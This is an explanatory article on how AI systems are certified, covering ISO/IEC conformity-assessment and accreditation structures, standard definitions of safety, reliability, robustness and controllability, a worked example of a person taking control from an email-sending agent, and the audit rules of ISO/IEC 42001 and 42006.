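# Certifying AI systems as safe and reliable: the criteria in international standards and the bodies that certify

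## How certification works and who takes part

Certification is written confirmation by an independent body that a product, organisation, process or person meets stated requirements. Makers of electrical goods and lifts have dealt with it for decades. Certification of artificial intelligence (AI) is recent and borrows most of its procedures and rules from those older industries, including the rules that certifiers must follow.

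Certification of management systems predates its use for AI. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation directs and checks its own work. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates for such systems at the end of 2025, about half of them for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. The survey also covered ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, for the first time.

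A standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements, recommendations or definitions. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish most of the international standards relevant to certifying AI. Their joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, drafts the international AI standards. The corresponding European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, drafts European AI standards, including those meant to support the EU's AI Act.

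The different roles are easier to see in an example, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. It scores each candidate's application form and CV against the vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. A software company builds the tool, employers pay for it, and applicants are affected by the ranking but have no say in the purchase.

### Who checks, and what counts as a check

The vocabulary of certification comes from ISO/IEC 17000, which SIST (2020), the Slovenian standards body, publishes in its European edition. Conformity assessment, the umbrella term, is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement is any "need or expectation that is stated". The requirement can be detailed or general, and it does not have to be a good one to meet the definition. If the only requirement on the ranking tool is that its maker document the known errors,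 a tool with serious errors conforms as long as they are documented.

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by who performs them. A software company that tests its own tool is performing a first-party assessment. An employer that sends someone to examine the tool before buying it is performing a second-party assessment, because the employer has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessment is performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

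According to the notes to these definitions, an outside consultant who acts on the software company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, so hiring an outsider does not by itself make an assessment independent. The notes also list regulators that protect consumers and the public as examples of second parties, since they represent the people who use the product. The standard has no term for attestation by a second party, so calling the state a "certifier" is slightly inaccurate under its definitions, though common and convenient.

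ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence narrowly, as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Under that definition, a certifier can still count as a third party when the company it assesses pays its fee. The standard defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, which it explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest.

An assessment can draw on several activities, including testing and auditing. Testing determines one or more characteristics by a set procedure. A laboratory might run the ranking tool on ten thousand old applications and measure how often two equally qualified people end up far apart in the ranking. An audit is broader, in that the auditor gathers information about a product or, often, a management system and evaluates it against requirements set beforehand. For the ranking tool, the auditor might read the company's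 complaint records and ask who has the authority to withdraw a faulty version.

The process ends with an attestation, a statement that the object meets the requirements. It is called a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if a third party does. Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, but its object is the certifier. ISO describes it as formal recognition that a certification body operates according to international standards. ISO/IEC 17000 states that the assurance these attestations provide "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

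### The chain above a certificate

A committee such as SC 42 writes the standard against which the software company's ranking tool would be certified, but it takes no part in the certification. ISO and IEC do not issue certificates either. When a company calls itself "ISO certified", it means that another firm has certified it against an ISO standard. ISO does not allow anyone to use its logo in connection with certification. IEC is slightly more involved in certification because it administers four conformity assessment systems, but the members of those systems do the certifying, as the Geneva Internet Platform's *Acronym* entry on IEC explains.

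Next, somebody has to turn the standard into a scheme, which specifies what objects it covers, which requirements apply to them, and how the certifier must assess them. The scheme's owner can be a government authority, a trade association, a group of certifiers or a single certifier. Schemes get less attention than standards and deserve more, because two certificates can name the same standard but have different terms. For example, one scheme for ranking tools might void the certificate whenever the company retrains the model, while another lets it run for three years regardless. ISO/IEC 17067, ISO's guide to designing schemes, originally dealt only with products, but the draft second edition extends it to schemes of every kind.

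The certification body then selects what to examine, tests or audits it, reviews the findings, and decides whether to issue the certificate. For management systems, the people who decide must be different from those who carried out the audit. After issuing a certificate, the body carries out surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks so that the certificate stays valid. The amount of surveillance a scheme requires matters a good deal for software, which can change soon after an audit.

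An accreditation body oversees the certification body. Its assessors read the certifier's files, sit in on some of its audits, and judge whether it is competent and impartial for a stated range of work. A certifier accredited for food safety must apply and pass an assessment for AI before its accreditation covers AI too. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. Buyers can look up accredited certificates for management systems in a public database, CertSearch. If a certificate is unaccredited, they can rely only on the certifier's reputation.

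According to ISO/IEC 17000, accreditation bodies can get their authority from government, public authorities, contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners. EU law requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, whereas in the United States several compete, including ANAB. An EU country may also designate a conformity assessment body as a notified body, which can then assess products under a particular EU law.

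### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies assess one another, with no higher authority above them. Each must show that it meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and does so through peer assessment, according to ANAB's *International Recognition* page. A team from other countries' accreditation bodies visits, examines the body's work and reports its findings. A council of members decides whether the body may join or stay in a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equally reliable.

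Europe's regional association is the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), which has 47 members, 44 of which have signed its arrangement. EA (2026) scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026 and had carried out 12 by the end of June. Most were routine re-evaluations or extensions to new fields of work, and one was an extraordinary evaluation of Montenegro's accreditation body, outside the normal cycle. Regional associations are also peer-evaluated. EA is evaluated every four years, according to its *Global ACI Recognition* page, and the latest evaluation was due in the second half of 2026.

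On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced the two world associations at the top of this structure, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for the accreditation of certifiers and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for that of laboratories and inspection bodies. Its single arrangement covers the scopes of their two arrangements (IAF, 2025). EA counts eleven scopes and, as of January 2026, 126 accreditation bodies as full members. Certificates with the old IAF and ILAC marks remain valid for now. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* page gives 1 January 2029 as the expected end date, or later if regulators or markets need more time.

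The merger went a little less smoothly than the official notices suggest, because Germany stayed out at first. In April 2026 its accreditation body, DAkkS, attended the new organisation's meetings in Prague only as an observer, while EA pressed for changes to the statutes. DAkkS (2026) noted that the decision to join lay with the federal economics ministry. By late September Global ACI (2026) had announced Germany as a full member and signatory. In November the organisation also signed an agreement with IEC. The two will encourage joint assessments and try to avoid duplicate work (Global ACI, 2026).

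Peer evaluation gives a foreign buyer or regulator a reason to trust a certificate, but it doesn't oblige them to accept it. According to DAkkS, mutual recognition follows only where a state refers to the arrangement in law, or where the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it in a contract. Otherwise, the software company's customers decide for themselves how far to trust its certificate. EA's slogan, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!", therefore promises too much. The Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network* page makes a narrower claim, giving the example of a Swiss test report that South Korea or the United States can accept without a further test.

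### What a certificate can be about

A certificate may cover an organisation, a product or service, a process, or a person. Three standards govern the certifiers: one for certifying organisations, one for products, services and processes, and one for people.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify an organisation's management system and sets a three-year cycle. The initial audit has two stages. The first largely checks that the organisation is ready, and the second examines whether the system works in practice. Surveillance audits follow at least once a year, with a fresh audit before the certificate expires. For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate would attest that the software company has a functioning way of managing AI risks, but not that the ranking tool ranks well.

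For that claim, the certifier would need to work under ISO/IEC 17065, which governs the certification of products, services and processes. The company could have a particular version of the ranking tool certified, or the service of ranking applicants for clients, or the process by which it trains and releases each new model. An advertisement can easily confuse the three. Certifying the development process gives some assurance about every version it produces, but less about any one version than testing that version would.

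ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify people, such as auditors who must show they can examine an AI system. A new edition came out in March 2026, and accredited certifiers have until 31 March 2029 to move to it. According to a summary by Global ACI (2026), one change is that certifiers that use AI themselves, for example to mark examinations, must monitor and validate its output, keep appropriate human oversight and make sure their staff are competent with the tools.

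### "Shall" and "should"

A document can be certified against only if it contains requirements, which ISO and IEC standards mark with "shall". "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company may decline to follow and still use the standard properly. These drafting rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, and ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers* reminds committees that they apply to every ISO and IEC International Standard. If a clause reads "the provider shall record each change to the model", an auditor can ask for the record and treat its absence as a breach, which the auditor could not do if the clause read "should record".

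The Directives also require committees to write requirements that a first, second or third party could assess equally well. Committees therefore leave open who does the checking. The demand for a certificate comes from outside the committee, usually from a customer, a law or a scheme owner.

A document's type also affects whether a certifier can work from it, though less than its name suggests. An International Standard needs the widest agreement among national members. Committees publish a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on a full standard. It may contain requirements, so a certifier could in principle work from one. A Technical Report collects data or describes the state of the art and contains no requirements. SC 42 has published all three types. In 2024 it published a Technical Specification on the controllability of AI systems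 (ISO/IEC TS 8200) and a Technical Report on AI in safety functions (ISO/IEC TR 5469).

Some full International Standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk, also contain only guidance. Offers to certify against guidance standards are an old problem outside AI. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023) warns buyers that offers of certification against ISO 20400, which gives guidance on sustainable purchasing, "have no value". It does allow an independent party to design its own assurance scheme that refers to the guidance and issue an opinion on the result. Such an opinion can be careful and useful, but its criteria are partly the assessor's own, so a reader has to look at them to know what the opinion means.

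People who accept all this machinery still disagree about what it should certify in the case of AI, and who should run it. There are five main views:

- Certify the organisation, by auditing how a company manages its AI work.
- Certify the product against the law, so that a system reaches the market only after an assessment of the legal requirements.
- Certify the product on engineering evidence, with tests and a structured argument that this system is safe enough for this use.
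- Send specialist auditors into the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.
- Make the state the certifier, with its own examiners and the power to refuse.

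## What safety, reliability and controllability mean in the standards

Supporters of all five views want a certificate to show that an AI system is safe, reliable or controllable. ISO and IEC define each of these concepts precisely, but mostly leave others to decide how much safety or reliability is enough.

### Safety

The basic definition of safety comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (2014). The guide is for committees that write standards, including those for lifts, toys and software. ISO/IEC confirmed it as current in July 2025.

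Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends partly on whether people can avoid or limit the harm once something goes wrong. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

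By Guide 51's definitions, the tool that ranks job applicants could be safe and still treat an applicant badly. If it wrongly ranks her last, she may lose a job, but she suffers no injury to her health or damage to her property. Software engineers use a somewhat wider definition of safety, which arc42's *ISO 25059*, a reference page on software quality, gives as avoiding harm to people, business, software, property or the environment.

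Guide 51 does not specify who decides what risk is tolerable. It lists four things that can determine the tolerable level of risk: society's current values, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as suitability and cost-effectiveness. It does not rank or weight them, so the same list can support both a manufacturer who rejects a safeguard as too expensive and a campaigner who calls the remaining risk unacceptable.

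Guide 51 asks each committee to decide who carries out the risk assessment. The committee can assess specific, known hazards itself and write the resulting requirements into the standard, so that a certifier only has to check the product against them. Or it can leave the assessment to the standard's users, usually manufacturers, who identify the hazards and judge the risks themselves. The certifier then checks a judgement made by its own client. Similarly, a note in IEC's vocabulary for electrical energy storage recommends defining intolerable risk case by case. Some engineering standards limit the manufacturer's freedom with integrity levels, which cap the rate of dangerous failures.

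Guide 51 also calls for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. Such advances may come once a decade for lifts, but for AI they could come several times within the three-year life of a management-system certificate.

Several of the Guide's other rules carry over to AI without much strain:

- Designers should first remove hazards through the design itself, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. A warning that "this ranking may contain errors" belongs to the last group and cannot replace the other two.
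- Committees must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A recruiter who reads only the top ten names on a list of two hundred is behaving predictably, whatever the manual recommends.
- A short or empty accident record does not necessarily mean that the risk is low. Most AI products are too new to have any other kind.
- Requirements should, where possible, state a performance that someone can verify. The Guide's example is a stopping distance for a machine travelling at 20 km/h.

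The Guide advises against using the word "safe" as a label. The public tends to take it to mean protection from all hazards, but every product carries some remaining risk. The Guide prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". By this advice, a certificate should avoid the phrase "safe AI" and name what the assessor checked, for example that the system halts within two seconds of a stop command.

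### Reliability, robustness and resilience

The main vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022). It defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, and resilience as the ability to return to working order quickly after an incident.

The ranking tool is reliable in this sense if it treats the same applications the same way on Monday and on Thursday, as its maker intended. It is robust if it performs as well when CVs arrive in an unusual layout or from an unfamiliar country. It is resilient if it recovers quickly after a server failure. The definitions don't specify what the maker intended, which circumstances count or how quickly the tool must recover, so somebody must decide these before a laboratory can test it.

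A second vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723 (*Trustworthiness — Vocabulary*, 2022), gives some terms several definitions because different fields use them differently. Reliability and resilience have two each. One definition of reliability comes from information security and matches the wording in ISO/IEC 22989. The other, from systems engineering, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A supplier that advertises a "reliable" system could mean either, but the engineering definition is more useful to a certifier because nobody can apply it without first stating the time and the conditions.

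ISO/IEC 25059 both defines such qualities and arranges them in a model. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) gives the draft second edition, which has nine main characteristics, including reliability, safety and security. Reliability has five parts: faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. The committee added robustness for AI. Safety also has five parts, including fail-safe behaviour and hazard warnings.

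In this model, robustness means maintaining the level of "functional correctness" "under any circumstances". Functional correctness is the degree to which the system gives correct results with the precision needed. According to a note, machine-learning systems usually don't provide it in all observed circumstances. A system can therefore be robust at a low level of correctness, as long as that level stays the same. A ranking tool that is right 70% of the time in every kind of case would be more robust than one that is right 95% of the time on ordinary CVs and 60% on unusual ones, though many employers would prefer the second. Testing also can't show that a system is robust under any circumstances, since a laboratory can only try some of them.

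The model sets no pass mark for any of this. Its stated use is as a common vocabulary and a checklist that a buyer can use to check whether a list of requirements is complete. An earlier report on trustworthiness in AI, TR 24028 (ISO/IEC, 2020), also excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

Both main documents are under revision. National members voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 25059 between December 2025 and March 2026. In that draft, the definition of "control" carries a note about social sustainability, evidently pasted from the entry above. CEN forecasts publication in July 2027, and until then the 2023 edition remains current. Europe adopted that edition unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024). The current edition of ISO/IEC 22989 dates from 2022. An amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), has completed its enquiry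 stage and is forecast for publication in March 2027. Work on another amendment began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology*, a project notice from the German standards body.

### Controllability

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is devoted to controllability. It uses the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, which describes controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how the system works.

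TS 8200 gives two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state to its controller clearly enough for the controller to act, so a stop button is not enough if the system gives no indication of what it is doing. The system must also be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A system with a detailed live display fails this second condition if the controller has no way to stop it.

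A controller is an "authorized human or another external agent". It works through control points, the parts of the system's interface where it can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. TS 8200 uses "engagement of control" for a controller taking over a set of control points and "disengagement of control" for releasing them. A transfer of control consists of both, with one controller replacing another.

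Control, as in engineering, means monitoring the output, comparing it with what was expected, and correcting any mismatch. Under these definitions, an AI system never controls itself. TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. So training a model to behave cautiously, or to stop when it detects its own mistake, may make it safer but not more controllable.

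The definitions do not require a human controller. ISO/IEC states in the introduction that the document "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling", so one AI system could supervise another and the pair could still meet both conditions. Writers on human-centred design use "controllability" more strictly. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), "human controllability" means that people keep the final right to decide, and have enough understanding of the situation and enough authority to exercise that right.

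#### Safe and unsafe states

TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state counts as unsafe, including an uncertain one, so engineers must treat a system as unsafe if they can't tell what state it is in. The worst case is an "out of control state", in which the system cannot receive or execute workable instructions, perhaps because a connection has failed or an attacker has interfered.

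The rule is hard to meet with deep learning. Designers are supposed to identify a system's states during development, and TS 8200 recommends states that last long enough to test and that qualified people can observe, for example through logs. It also says that nobody can fully determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. If an unidentified state counts as an uncertain one, the maker of a deep-learning system cannot rule out unsafe states altogether. The maker can, however, provide a reliable way to move the system from any state to a known safe one.

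A system can fail at its task and still be in a safe state in this sense, or meet its specification while in an unsafe one. TS 8200 gives the example of a system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted the applicant's credit risk. The system has failed, but according to TS 8200 this doesn't mean it has entered an unsafe state. The applicant might disagree, because she has suffered an unwanted consequence and the definition doesn't specify whose wishes count.

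#### The cost of taking over

TS 8200 counts the resources that control uses, and any effects it has on the surroundings, as the cost of control. It treats the cost of transferring control separately. Ideally, a transfer stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupts the system and the controller as little as possible. The introduction gives no figures for these limits. It also warns of uncertainty in both the system and the controller during a transfer, which designers should remove or reduce.

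A change of state can irreversibly alter the system's environment, and TS 8200 advises careful thought about this in areas such as manufacturing. Control counts as effective only if it works as intended, acts through the correct span of control, and has acceptable side effects. Whether side effects are acceptable again depends on who is judging them.

TS 8200 also sets out levels of controllability and requirements for it, with separate requirements for systems that keep learning in use. It distinguishes functional from non-functional tests for checking controllability. In ordinary software practice, a functional test checks whether the stop command works, and a non-functional test might measure how long the command takes.

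The document's purpose shifted slightly during drafting. The original proposal, published by BSI, the British standards body, referred to guiding systems to behave as intended "and within functional safety limits". The introduction to the published document omits that phrase but extends safety concerns from end-users to "users and other persons".

### A worked example: taking over from an agent

Suppose the software company adds an agent to its ranking tool. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. This one works in a web browser and emails interview invitations to the 200 highest-ranked applicants. A scheduling program starts and supervises it. After the agent has sent 40 emails, the recruiter notices that the interview date is wrong.

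Commercial agents already allow this kind of takeover. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists examples under "mechanisms for control transfer", including OpenAI's Operator, an agent whose user can hover over its virtual browser and take control. In the terms of TS 8200, the recruiter's intervention would go as follows:

1. The recruiter reads the activity log, which shows "sending invitations, 40 of 200". This is an observation of the system's state.
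2. Her account has permission to intervene, so she can act as a controller. Until now the scheduling program has been the controller. A colleague at the same screen without that permission could not take its place.
3. The agent's control points include a pause button, the browser's mouse and keyboard, access to the email account, and the ranking settings. The span of control for stopping the messages consists of the first three.
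4. She selects "take control". The scheduling program releases those control points (disengagement), she takes them over (engagement), and a message on the screen confirms it. Control has now transferred. A transfer is only a handover, however, and she has not yet corrected anything. She may also be unsure whether message 41 has gone out.
5. She presses pause. This is the act of control, and it causes a transition from the state "sending" to the state "paused". If the transition fails, the system can return to its earlier state and she can try again.
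6. If message 41 might be half-processed, the paused state is uncertain and therefore unsafe. The designers can prevent this by making each sending an atomic operation, one that either happens completely or does not happen at all.
7. She corrects the date and hands the control points back. She disengages and the scheduling program engages again.

The transfer took the recruiter several minutes, which she spent reading the log, and delayed the other 160 applicants. The 40 messages already sent are irreversible side effects of the agent's work, because no control point can recall them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, concludes that such external actions need a gate, because local controls cannot reverse a sent message. With a gate, the recruiter would approve the invitations before the agent sent any.

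If the connection had dropped while the agent kept sending from a remote server, the agent would have been in an out-of-control state. In a thorough functional test, the tester would interrupt the agent at many points, including halfway through a message and with the connection cut, and check each time that it stopped and that the log matched what it had sent.

### The same word in cars and in law

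A car engineer may understand "controllability" in a certificate quite differently. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved. According to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility, they can include the driver, passengers and anyone near the vehicle.

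Engineers who apply ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability is an estimate of how likely people are to avoid the harm, rated from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and it is used to calculate risk. In TS 8200, controllability is a property of the machine. For example, a car's brakes might respond perfectly to every instruction, as TS 8200 requires, while its steering could fail too suddenly for any driver to react in time. The steering failure would rate C3 under ISO 26262.

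The car industry's definition is hard to apply when there is no driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to supplement it. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they must react. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, before a fault causes harm.

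They grade transferability from T0 (best) to T3 (no workable fallback), and compare the grade that test evidence supports with the one that the design promises:

ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

Suppose a lorry's maker claims T1 for its design, but the evidence supports only T2 on roads where the shoulder is often blocked. The gap is then +1, and the maker must qualify its claim, test further, or keep the lorry off those roads. The grade depends on the lower end of the confidence range for the fallback's success rate, so a few lucky tests do little to raise it. The proposal makes the evidence more exact, but Shinde and colleagues leave the acceptance thresholds to be decided according to the type of vehicle, the conditions and the stakeholders' tolerance for risk.

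The EU's AI Act uses another term, human oversight, which it requires for high-risk AI systems. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) divides human oversight into understanding the system, monitoring it and intervening in it. TS 8200 calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, while *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) calls oversight a precondition for human intervention. Both claims hold, because a person can intervene only if the control works and they are paying attention. But a system controlled only by another program could satisfy the definition of controllability in TS 8200 without providing any human oversight.

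Even the AI standards use "control" and related terms in different senses. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 lists "user controllability", how well a user can intervene in time, under interaction, and "intervenability", how well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm, under security. In ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, "control" refers to an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk. An audit report that finds "adequate controls" may therefore be describing a company's well-kept approval procedure, even if its product has no stop button. ISO and IEC are aware of the overlap between committees, and one of their working groups maintains an inventory of trustworthiness work, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026).

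The table sets out the main criteria as a certifier would meet them.

| Criterion | Definition | Numerical threshold? | Can a body certify against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (Guide 51) | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | None; tolerable risk depends on context and society's values | No. The Guide is for committees, and a certifier needs a standard or scheme with requirements for the product |
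| Reliability (ISO/IEC 22989) | Consistent intended behaviour and results | None | Not on its own. Someone must first specify the behaviour, the period and the conditions |
| Robustness (draft ISO/IEC 25059) | Maintaining the level of functional correctness under any circumstances | None | Not on its own. A contract or scheme must supply the level and the test conditions |
| Resilience (ISO/IEC 22989) | Returning to working order quickly after an incident | None; "quickly" has no figure | Not on its own. Someone must set a recovery time |
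| Controllability (TS 8200) | A human or other external agent can intervene in how the system works | None in the definition or its two conditions | Possibly. A scheme could use its requirements, though the introduction describes the document as primarily guidance |

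## The case for certifying the organisation

Certifying a system as safe or reliable requires a set level of risk or performance to check it against. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, the company seeking certification sets that level. The certifier examines how the company sets its levels and whether it keeps to them.

### Why the company and not the product

AI products change quickly. If the software company releases a new version of its applicant-ranking tool every week, test results from March are weak evidence about the version on sale in June. Some systems also keep learning in use, so their behaviour can shift without a new release. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces unaltered, lists this continued learning as one reason AI needs special care.

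Uses of the ranking tool also vary. A bank might use it to shortlist two hundred graduates, and a hospital might use it to choose one surgeon. An error rate that is tolerable for the bank's purpose could be serious for the hospital's.

An outsider cannot retest every version of an AI system in every use, but can check that the company employs competent people who look for what might go wrong, look again when something changes, and have the authority to act. If it does, the assurance extends to future versions.

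*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports the Standards Council of Canada's view that the standard requires policy, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool". Certifiers agree. When DEKRA (2025) announced its accreditation, one of its vice-presidents argued that organisations "need proven governance" to use AI responsibly at scale. DEKRA sells these audits, but the validity of the argument doesn't depend on that.

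Information security offers a precedent. Companies get certified to ISO/IEC 27001 for how they manage security, and Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 such certificates. Nobody certifies a company's network as unbreakable, since it changes constantly. The certifier Schellman calls the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, "a close cousin" of ISO/IEC 27001 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

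The argument depends on the claim that well-run companies make safer systems. This claim is plausible but empirical, and the main evidence for or against it comes from older management-system standards.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The company starts by setting the scope of its management system. It considers what its AI systems are for and works out its role in relation to each, such as producer, provider or user. It identifies the interested people and organisations and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. Then it decides whether the scope will cover the whole company or only part of it, and documents the decision.

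Top management issues an AI policy. The policy has to suit the company's purpose and commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Management also makes named roles responsible for keeping the system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance.

The company has the most freedom in the next step, risk assessment, where it sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For each risk, it estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk more loosely than Guide 51, as the "effect of uncertainty", whether good or bad. A note allows a company to use Guide 51's definition if that fits its field.

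A separate impact assessment covers people outside the company. The company must assess how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It documents the result and considers it in the risk assessment. It may share the result with those affected, but it decides who they are and whether sharing is appropriate.

To treat the risks, the company chooses controls, meaning measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them under nine headings. They include:

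- a process for reporting concerns about the company's role with an AI system
- a record of where the data came from
- event logs, at least while the system is in use
- a way for interested parties to report harm
- defined measures for verifying and validating the system, with criteria for using them

The company need not adopt every control in the annex, and it can design its own. It must compare its chosen controls with the annex to make sure it has left out nothing necessary. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A company may exclude a control because its own risk assessment found no need for it. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

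The company then repeats this work. It reassesses risks at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. It audits itself, and top management reviews the findings. When something falls short of a requirement, the company corrects it, looks for the cause and checks whether the same fault exists elsewhere. The argument from speed depends heavily on which changes count as "significant". A company with weekly releases has to decide this for itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical threshold.

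### How the audit runs

The certifier's audit has the same two stages as other management-system audits. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, sets out the rules clause by clause.

In stage one, the auditors study the client's documents on its policy, risk assessment and chosen controls. They need to understand the design well enough to plan stage two, and the certifier reviews their written report before stage two begins. In stage two, they must also confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, watch people work and read records. They see only a sample, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so.

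When the auditors find a breach, they record a nonconformity. They must tie it to a specific requirement and describe the evidence. They may not suggest the cause or the solution, since they would then be advising the client they are judging. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage two, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan is enough.

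A surveillance audit need not cover the whole management system, but it always includes the company's internal audits, its management review, complaints, changes, and how the company advertises its certificate. The certifier can also audit at short notice, for instance after a complaint. The recertification audit covers the whole system. If the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the company doesn't fix the problems, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

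According to a note in NABCB's checklist, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditors judge whether the management system can keep the client within the law, but they don't establish that the client has obeyed it.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for certifiers

The general rules for certifiers apply equally to a bakery's quality system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds what AI requires.

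#### Competence

ISO sets separate knowledge requirements for those who review an application and choose the audit team, those who audit, and those who review the report and decide on certification. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI systems, plus 24 hours of relevant training and some earlier audit experience. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A, understand machine-learning methods, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system.

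One year is little experience for someone who has to judge a developer's plan for testing a large model. The person who makes the final decision can know even less, provided another employee with full competence has reviewed the report. Team leaders need experience under an auditor who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few such auditors existed, so ISO accepts experience from three information-security audits instead during a transition of up to two years after the year of publication.

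#### Audit time

The certifier calculates audit time in auditor-days of eight hours. It begins with the number of people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI systems and the client's role. JSA's *JIS Q42006*, the draft Japanese edition, gives the full table, of which these are some rows:

| People involved | AI producer | AI provider or AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
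| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28.0 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

The certifier then adjusts for five factors: the number of regulatory frameworks, AI systems, systems with a high-risk or sensitive purpose, third-party contracts, and controls beyond Annex A. An annex suggests values for these adjustments, such as one day for an extra regulatory framework and 0.1 days for an extra control.

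In one of the annex's examples, a producer with 125 people supplies a single AI system for use in cars. It works under two regulatory frameworks and has two extra controls:

12 + 1 + 0.2 = 13.2 auditor-days

In another example, an employer with 10,500 staff uses one AI system to track everyone's working hours and efficiency. The certifier counts 427 people as involved in the system's life cycle, which gives 11 days, and adds one day for a second regulatory framework. It adds none for the effect on employees' rights, because the base figure already allows for one sensitive purpose. The calculation therefore depends mostly on how many people run the system and hardly at all on how many it affects.

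The annex also offers a second method, which multiplies the base figure by a factor between 0.7 and 2. Its example, another producer with 125 people, gets an increase of 10% to 50%, for a total of 13.2 to 18 days. The headcount can also be disputed, because Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises clients to include third-party vendors, while a note in JSA's text excludes external service providers.

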